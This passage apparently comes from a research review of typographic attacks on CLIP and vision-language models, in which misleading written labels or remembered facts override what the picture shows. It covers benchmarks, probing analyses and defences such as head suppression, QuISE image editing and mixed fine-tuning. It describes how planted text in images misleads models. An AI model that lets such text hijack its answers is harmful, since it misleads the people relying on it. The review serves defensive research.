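The same team later found the heads without adding any text to pictures. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to break each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active for any one image. For each feature, they took the images that activated it most and calculated the average cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. This average is high for a feature that responds to mallards, because its images all show similar ducks, but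 low for one that responds to writing, because bottle labels, book covers and engraved plaques have little in common besides the writing. A low average similarity therefore marks a head that carries lettering.

The table shows average accuracy over five encoders, with heads chosen by each method.

| How the heads were chosen | Ordinary pictures (%) | RTA-100 (%) | Sticky notes from 2022 (%) | ImageNet with added text (%) |
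|---|---|---|---|---|
| None switched off | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 57.7 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 71.4 |
| Text's share of the score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| Similarity of activating images | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 75.3 |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H on the sticky notes. The similarity method lowered scores on ordinary pictures by one point on average, but by 3.3 points for the largest encoder. A variant that switches off a head only when it is unusually active reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

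As a control, Liu and colleagues switched off random sets of late heads, testing twenty sets per encoder. On ImageNet pictures with added text, this changed accuracy by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the encoder, while switching off the heads chosen by similarity raised it by 12.8 to 23.3 points. Random sets also hurt performance on ordinary pictures much more. The choice of heads matters, though for the largest encoder the best random set raised accuracy by 12.6 points, almost as much as the chosen set.

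In another control, the researchers replaced the real words in their scoring images with scrambled, unreadable characters and ranked the heads again by the text's share of the score. The two rankings were almost the same for one encoder (a rank correlation of 0.978) and similar for another (0.794). The heads seem to respond to anything that looks like writing, whether or not it has meaning. They may pick out patches with lettering and pass on whatever those patches contain, including the word's identity if it is legible. That would fit Hufe and colleagues' finding that the word becomes identifiable from the class token only after these heads have acted.

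### The same encoder inside a VLM

In a VLM, switching off the encoder's lettering heads helps very little, which suggests that the written word overrides the picture outside the encoder. In their July study, Liu and colleagues tested seven VLMs from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families on RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text. Many VLMs have no class token, so the team set the chosen heads' outputs to zero for every patch. Average accuracy rose by between 0.01 and 1.73 points. Qwen3-VL 8B, for example, went from 70.11% to 71.69%.

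Even these gains may have little to do with which heads were chosen. In the November study, a random set of heads did about as well as the chosen ones on the easy and medium questions. On the hard questions, the chosen heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166. InternVL3.5 8B hardly changed.

A likely reason is that a VLM has no comparable bottleneck. CLIP's answer depends on one vector, so a word can affect the answer only through that vector. A VLM's backbone receives the patch vectors, including those that cover the note, and can extract the word from them directly. Hufe and colleagues give this as a limitation of their method for models such as LLaVA.

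The direct route also carries information about the object. All the LLaVA models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested on SCAM use the same OpenAI encoder. Used alone, as a CLIP-type model, that encoder chose the object over the handwritten word in 33.85% of the photographs. LLaVA with a 34-billion-parameter backbone chose the object in 84.85%. So for at least about 590 of the 1,162 photographs, the encoder's image vector favoured the word but the full model still gave the right answer. Unless LLaVA's later training changed the encoder a great deal, the encoder's patch vectors still carried information about the object in photographs that CLIP labelled wrongly.

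The smaller LLaVA models did much worse with the same encoder, so the backbone probably matters too. Westerhoff and colleagues found that, with some exceptions, larger backbones resisted misleading words better. The larger backbones also did better on reading tests, so poor reading doesn't explain their resistance. Among CLIP-type models, however, size made no noticeable difference to the drop in accuracy.

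Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the weakness comes from the encoder and that a strong backbone can compensate for it. But replacing LLaVA's encoder with a more robust one brought no clear gain in their own test, which counts against the first claim. They had ranked the encoders by their performance as CLIP-type models, which depends on a single image vector, and that ranking may not apply to the patch vectors that LLaVA uses. They also cite *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), in which an encoder trained to withstand adversarial attacks did make LLaVA more robust, including to typographic changes. The encoder therefore probably matters, but its score on misleading words is a poor guide to how the finished VLM will behave.

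Bias from remembered facts may increase with model size, the opposite of the pattern for misleading words. When Vo and colleagues tested open models on VLMBias, the bias rate rose from 52.56% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model to 67.94% for the 72-billion-parameter one, and from 58.96% to 72.31% between Mistral's smaller and larger Pixtral models. CounterCount mostly showed the reverse, so the contrast with misleading words is uncertain.

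### Does the backbone override what the encoder detects?

Vo and colleagues looked for the point at which a correct count gets lost, using a method called linear probing. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal vectors while the network itself stays fixed. For a vector h, it estimates the probability that an animal has five legs rather than four:

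p(five legs) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts only the weights w and the number b. If the probe does well on new pictures, the vectors must contain something that distinguishes the two groups.

The model was LLaVA-OneVision, the small VLM that had trouble telling four rectangles from five, with a SigLIP encoder and a backbone of half a billion parameters. The researchers generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, trained the probes on 5,598 of them and tested them on 696. They ran the same test on the rectangles and on the animal pictures cropped to the legs. At each stage, they averaged the vectors over all positions before training the probe.

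| What gives the answer | Whole animals (%) | Cropped to the legs (%) | Rectangles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26 | 95.98 | 99.42 |
| Probe after the projector | 91.24 | 93.39 | 98.41 |
| Probe on the backbone's last layer | 89.08 | 95.40 | 100.00 |
| The full model | 49.71 | 41.95 | 65.52 |

The probe on the encoder's output was right for 663 of the 696 test pictures of whole animals. The full model was right for only 346, because it almost always answered "4" (a bias rate of 99.43%). Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides that information with a memorised fact.

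The first part of that conclusion is well supported for this model, since the probe could not have reached 95% with a blind encoder. But the probe may have detected something other than the leg. If the researchers made these animals as they did those in VLMBias, an image generator drew a four-legged version and then edited in a fifth leg. The edit may leave faint traces elsewhere in the picture, and a probe trained on thousands of examples could learn to detect those instead. Editing some four-legged animals without adding a leg would test this. The probe did even better on the rectangles, which makes this less of a worry.

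The second part is less well supported. Vo and colleagues interpret the fall from 95.26% to 89.08% as a sign that the language model increasingly pushes the vectors towards the memorised answer. But about two-thirds of that fall occurs in the projector, before the vectors reach the backbone, and the backbone accounts for the remaining 2.16 points, or 15 pictures. With the cropped animals and the rectangles, the probe did better on the backbone's last layer than after the projector. The information about the fifth leg evidently reaches the last layer, but the model fails to use it.

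The results with rectangles suggest that memory only partly explains the errors. A probe on the last layer distinguished four from five every time, yet the model often miscounted the rectangles, even with no remembered fact to mislead it. The probe averaged over all positions, while a language model produces its answer from the last one, so the count may be present in the image vectors without ever reaching that position. A probe that read only the last position, layer by layer, could show whether the count is missing there or is present but overridden by the usual number.

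A probe shows that a classifier trained to find information can find it, but not that the model itself has learned to do so, which here would mean turning the vectors into the word "five". The near-constant answer of "4" is still good evidence of a prior, and together with a usable count, this wrong answer suggests that the problem lies in the backbone.

The backbone is also very small, at half a billion parameters. A larger one might use the count better or have memorized the usual number more strongly. Outsiders can't probe closed models such as GPT-4.1, but changing the prompt gives indirect evidence about them. Vo and colleagues showed two models labeled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, described the labels as verified, and hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs.

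| Model | Accuracy, question alone (%) | Accuracy, examples and hint (%) | Bias rate, question alone (%) | Bias rate, examples and hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.52 | 60.81 | 79.67 | 30.40 |
| o4-mini | 0.18 | 8.30 | 97.25 | 13.04 |

GPT-4.1's improvement may not show that its vectors already contained the extra leg, because 68 of the 91 animals in the test were mammals with five legs. A model that responded to the hint by answering "5" every time, without using the picture, would have scored 75%. The result for o4-mini is more informative because it stopped giving the usual number in most cases, but 79% of its answers were then some other wrong number. Weakening the prior was not enough to make it count correctly, so memory cannot have been the only obstacle.

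In another experiment, Vo and colleagues found that models can attend to the correct region of a picture and still give a wrong answer. Attention weights show where a model takes information from, but information about a fourth stripe, for example, can reach the model without determining its count.

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) follows the competition through the layers of the backbone, using pictures such as a blue strawberry. The models' predictions at first reflected the remembered colour, then moved towards the visible one in the middle and later layers. In these tests, the final answer usually matched the picture. Adding a suitable vector to the model's internal state could also push the answer towards either colour. These results support the view that the backbone holds both answers for a time. The outcome may differ from the fifth-leg case because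 a strawberry's colour covers most of its surface, whereas a fifth leg is a small detail that the model has to count.

### From location to training data

In CLIP-type models, the location of the bias is strong evidence about its source. When such a model calls the clock a taxi, the attention heads responsible are in an encoder trained on images and their captions, so a text-only corpus played no direct part. This evidence is weaker in a VLM, because many developers train the encoder and backbone together, and the backbone's errors can then change the encoder.

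A bias in the backbone is weak evidence that the bias came from the text-only corpus, because most backbones also train on captions and questions about images. Probing a model or switching off its attention heads tests only the finished weights, so these methods cannot show at which stage of training the model learned that dogs have four legs.

A model may learn a fact from text but learn to rely on it from training on images. Suppose a backbone learns from text that dogs have four legs and then trains on thousands of questions about ordinary photographs. Whenever a question asks about a dog's legs, "4" is correct, so a model that recognises the dog and skips the counting does as well in training as one that counts. Probing such a model would show what Vo and colleagues found, that the encoder registers the fifth leg but the model answers "4". Nobody has tested this account directly, but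 it fits their result as well as the text-corpus explanation does.

Freezing the backbone, so that developers train only the projector on images and leave the language model's weights as they were after text training, would help to separate the two. If such a VLM still answered "3" for the four-striped shoe, and did so more often with the name above it, the stored fact could well have come from text, because the backbone could not have learned it from pictures. The projector would remain a possible source, since it could learn from captioned photographs to turn any Adidas shoe into vectors that resemble the typed words "three stripes". Developers could check for that with a probe between the projector and the backbone. If the probe still distinguished four stripes from three, the projector would at least not have erased the difference.

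## Can the bias be reduced without stopping the model from reading?

A VLM that ignored all writing would not mistake a clock labelled "taxi" for a taxi, but it also couldn't read a street sign, a medicine label or an invoice. Switching off the attention heads that carry information about lettering makes CLIP worse at reading, and filtering pictures with text out of the training data may do the same. A useful remedy would let the model read when the question requires it and otherwise rely on the rest of the picture. Even then, the model could still rely on remembered facts and miscount the stripes on an unlabelled four-striped shoe, so a remedy that works on false labels needs a separate test for errors of this kind.

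### A test of when to read

In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) built RIO-Bench, a benchmark based on this choice. They started from TextVQA, a collection of questions about the writing in everyday photographs. The photographs also have labels for the objects in them, so they could ask about either the writing or an object in each of 3,166 test scenes. They then added misleading text for each kind of question.

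| Question | Original photograph | Photograph with misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four objects is in the picture? | Writing is not needed | The added word names one of the three wrong options |
| A question about the writing | The model must read | The model must read the right words and disregard the added ones |

For each reading question, a language model wrote a plausible wrong answer, such as "Go" where a sign says "Stop". The researchers placed it in the image, away from the words needed to answer correctly.

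Six open VLMs answered 92% to 97% of the object questions correctly on the original photographs, but only 51% to 74% when the image contained a misleading word. Words that named similar objects were the most misleading. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 71.5% when the word named an object distantly related to the right one and 58.0% when it named a closely related one. Accuracy on the reading questions fell less, by 4 to 9 points.

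### Telling the model what to do

The easiest remedy to try is a different prompt. Waseda and colleagues tested one proposed by Cheng and colleagues, which asks the model first to describe colours, shapes and composition in detail, and then to answer from that description. When the picture contained misleading words, the prompt improved object recognition in four of the six models and worsened it in the other two. On the original photographs, it lowered reading accuracy in five of the six, for example from 84.6% to 71.4% for Qwen2.5-VL. This is unsurprising because the prompt asks for a visual description even when the question is about the writing. It also doubled the time per answer.

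Another prompt instructs the VLM to look for suspicious text or logos before it answers. Lu and colleagues tested it on four VLMs and found average gains of 2 to 12 points for three and a small loss for GPT-4.1 mini. With the prompt, 2.3% to 13.0% of the answers that had been right despite the attack became wrong.

Prompts also only slightly reduce the bias that comes from remembered facts. In CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they could see. Average accuracy on the altered images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%, and the bias rate fell by 4.8 points. People scored about 97.5% with or without the warning. On VLMBias, Vo and colleagues told models to rely only on the image or to double-check their answers, which raised accuracy by only about two points on average.

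If the models could count the parts reliably and merely preferred the usual number, a plain instruction to count should help much more than it does. Either the instruction barely weakens the prior, or the models have no accurate count to use instead. For o4-mini, the earlier test with examples and a hint at least partly supports the second explanation.

### Changing the words in the picture

Lu and colleagues' method, QuISE, edits the picture instead of the prompt. It needs no access to the model's weights, so it also works on closed models. It replaces words that might influence the answer with words that have nothing to do with the question:

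1. The VLM transcribes the words in the picture, and text-detection software locates them.
2. The VLM selects the words that might affect its answer to the current question.
3. Software erases those words. The VLM then checks possible replacements from a fixed list and keeps two that are irrelevant to both the question and the picture.
4. Software writes the two replacements into two separate copies of the picture.
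5. The VLM answers the question for each copy. If the two answers agree, QuISE accepts them. Otherwise, it keeps the VLM's answer to the unedited picture.

For the clock with the "taxi" note, the two replacement words might be "theory" and "value". If asked what the object is, the VLM should answer "clock" for both copies, and QuISE replaces the original answer, "taxi", with "clock". If asked what is written on the note, the VLM will give two different answers, so QuISE keeps "taxi", which is correct for this question.

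The researchers compared QuISE with the prompt about suspicious text on 8,558 pictures with misleading words. More than half of the pictures came from Qraitem and colleagues' harder benchmark.

| Model | No defence (%) | Prompt about suspicious text (%) | QuISE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46.8 | 52.0 | 78.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 43.8 | 46.2 | 73.3 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 33.2 | 45.2 | 63.4 |
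| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 71.9 | 85.8 |

QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that misleading words caused, and introduced errors in about 1% or less of the answers that were already right. On 9,006 predictions about ordinary pictures that required no reading, it made no correct answer wrong. It still left many errors in the hardest cases. On Qraitem and colleagues' benchmark, it raised InternVL3.5's accuracy from 4.5% to 39.2%.

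QuISE lowers the model's score on questions that require reading. On ordinary pictures with no misleading text, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its usual reading score, presumably because the two copies sometimes lead to the same wrong answer, for instance when the VLM reads another word that QuISE left in place. With a single edited copy and no check for agreement, it kept about 40%. Deleting the selected words outright was slightly better against attacks, by 0.9 to 2.5 points, but kept much less of the reading score. QuISE also requires several extra calls to the VLM for each question.

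These results are good evidence that the written word causes most of the errors on false labels, because the model usually answers correctly once the word is changed. QuISE cannot help with an unlabelled shoe with four stripes, because there is no word to edit. If the title "Adidas" appears above the shoe, QuISE could at best undo the harm from the title, and only if the VLM flagged the brand name as something that might affect a count of stripes. The models in VLMBias did badly even without a title, so most of the problem would remain.

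### Training a model to choose

The early training methods were for CLIP-type models. Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui published in 2023, learns one artificial word and puts it before each class name in the labels, without changing either encoder. When Liu and colleagues tested it on five encoders, average accuracy on RTA-100 rose from 55.1% to 63.6%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed (81.5% to 81.4%). The prefix doesn't change a picture's vector, so if a picture was classified correctly with the prefix but misclassified without it, its vector must already have contained usable information about the object.

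PAINT (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) changes the model's weights. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on a task that the original does badly, such as naming objects with misleading labels, and then mixes the two sets of weights:

new weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

A larger α gives the new task more influence but moves the model further from the original. The aim is to gain the new ability without losing the old ones. But the mixed weights apply to every later task, whereas a user can leave out the defensive prefix when the words in the image matter.

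Neither method was designed for VLMs that generate text. For those models, Waseda and colleagues compared two kinds of fine-tuning, each on 16,000 examples. One used only questions about objects in images with misleading text, so the model could always do well by ignoring the text. The other used half object questions and half reading questions, both with misleading text.

| Model and training | Object questions, misleading word (%) | Reading questions, original photo (%) | Reading questions, misleading text (%) |
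|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, no extra training | 68.3 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| Object questions only | 97.6 | 15.3 | 12.0 |
| Both kinds of question | 97.0 | 53.2 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, no extra training | 72.4 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| Object questions only | 98.7 | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Both kinds of question | 98.7 | 84.1 | 85.1 |

Training on object questions alone nearly eliminated the effect of false labels but damaged the models' ability to read, very badly in LLaVA. Training on both kinds of question gave almost the same protection, and the models read about as well as before. The mixed training also barely changed Qwen2.5-VL's average score on other material (diagrams, charts, documents and infographics), which was 85.1% before training and 84.7% after.

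Despite their near-perfect scores on object questions, the models may not have learned to ignore the added words. After the mixed training, Qwen2.5-VL scored 98.0% on the original photographs and 99.2% with the most similar misleading words. A model that ignored the added word should do no better with it than without it. The word always named a wrong option in both training and testing, so a model could learn to read the word and rule that option out. Such a model might answer incorrectly when the label is correct. RIO-Bench does not include added labels that name the right object, but including some would be an easy way to test this.

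Waseda and colleagues also applied the mixed training to one part of the model at a time. When they trained only the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy on object questions with misleading words rose from 65.9% to 98.5%, the same as with both parts trained. When they trained only the vision encoder, accuracy fell to 62.3%. Training only the encoder raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy from 73.7% to 83.8% but made its reading worse. These results agree with the weak effect of switching off the encoder's lettering heads in VLMs, and suggest that whether a VLM follows a written word depends mostly on its language model. However, Qwen's reading scores did not change when only the encoder was trained, so the training may have altered that encoder very little.

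The encoder could perhaps play a larger role if it were told what the question requires. Most encoders process a picture the same way whatever the user asks. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that also receives a written instruction. When a photograph had the name of another class written across it, the instruction could make the encoder's output vector represent either the lettering or the object. An instruction to ignore the text made the encoder harder to mislead.

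Training on 16,000 examples can change how a VLM treats writing, which fits Deng and colleagues' result with 1,000 examples of misleading typed text. A short period of later training can override whatever habit the original training creates. This does not reveal where the habit came from, since the new examples could override one learned from plain text, captions or transcription tasks. It also does not show any effect on remembered facts, because the object questions in RIO-Bench are about what is present in ordinary scenes. A model that answers them correctly could still count three stripes on the altered shoe. Running the trained models on VLMBias, with and without the subject's name, would test this directly.

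### Making the model look more closely

When the bias comes from remembered facts, the obvious remedy is to direct the model to the part it has to count. Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much attention two VLMs gave to those parts. Qwen3-VL 8B gave them 35.2% more attention when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and Gemma 3 4B gave them 19.6% more.

The researchers then increased attention to the relevant image patches by multiplying the weights on them by two or three in selected heads. If a head gives 10% of its attention to the legs and 90% to everything else, tripling the first share changes it to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.90), or 25%. Average accuracy over 14 open models rose by 3.3 points, and the bias rate fell by 4.0 points. These are the best results from 12 settings per model, and the researchers marked the relevant parts by hand, so this is roughly an upper limit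 for the method as tested. The models had evidently left some usable evidence unused, but recovering it corrected only a small share of the errors.

Enlarging the relevant part of the picture had mixed results. PriVE-Bench, the benchmark in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, has 1,469 altered pictures, including some brain scans. The alterations include missing parts, unusual counts, changed logos and other unexpected features of objects. In the companion test, PriVE-Tools, models answer the same question when given a crop or an enlarged view of the changed region. The table shows the result for whichever of the two views worked better for each model.

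| Model | Accuracy, no extra view (%) | Better view | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in bias rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.7 | Crop | +4.5 | −4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.6 | Zoom | +11.8 | −10.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 31.6 | Zoom | −1.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 40.3 | Crop | −2.2 | +2.9 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 27.5 | Zoom | +0.5 | −5.8 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 37.5 | Crop | −5.7 | −2.8 |
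| Gemma 3 12B | 39.7 | Zoom | −5.2 | +6.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.5 | Zoom | −0.7 | +2.8 |

Both closed models improved, but five of the six open ones did worse even with their better view. With a crop, the larger InternVL model gave the usual answer less often, but its accuracy fell because it gave more unclear or unrelated answers. Across all the models, an enlarged view lowered counting accuracy by 3.1 points. The researchers had drawn the views around the right region, so the models did not have to find it themselves.

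This is hard to reconcile with the large gain from removing the backgrounds in VLMBias. The difference may come from the wording, because the prompts in PriVE-Bench deliberately mention the usual fact before asking the question. The prompt therefore still supplies a verbal cue even when cropping removes the visual one. The two studies also used different models and pictures. Testing the same models on the same crops with a neutral question would show how much the wording matters.

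A VLM with image tools can, in principle, crop and enlarge a picture, and some VLMs can point to each object as they count. Marking every stripe before giving a total should make it harder to answer from memory. Vo and colleagues found that VLMs underused both abilities, which they attribute to overconfidence caused by the bias. If that is right, adding tools will not be enough, because a model biased towards answering "3" may never enlarge the shoe. Developers would have to train or require models to inspect the picture before answering.

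### Reasoning for longer

Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to check its answer. Alzahrani and colleagues turned on the reasoning modes of four open models and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer. Accuracy on altered images rose by an average of 3.8 points on questions with answer options and 4.6 points on questions without them, about the same gain as from a one-line warning.

Vo and colleagues found that accuracy on a subset of VLMBias questions rose with the number of reasoning tokens, to about 40%, and then declined. They call the decline overthinking. But models may also write the most when a question is hard, in which case long reasoning would accompany wrong answers without causing them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask the same questions with different limits on reasoning.

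More reasoning can make a model easier to mislead with a false label, as it usually did in the tests by Lee, Kim and Lee. A developer who turns on reasoning to improve counting could therefore make this bias worse.
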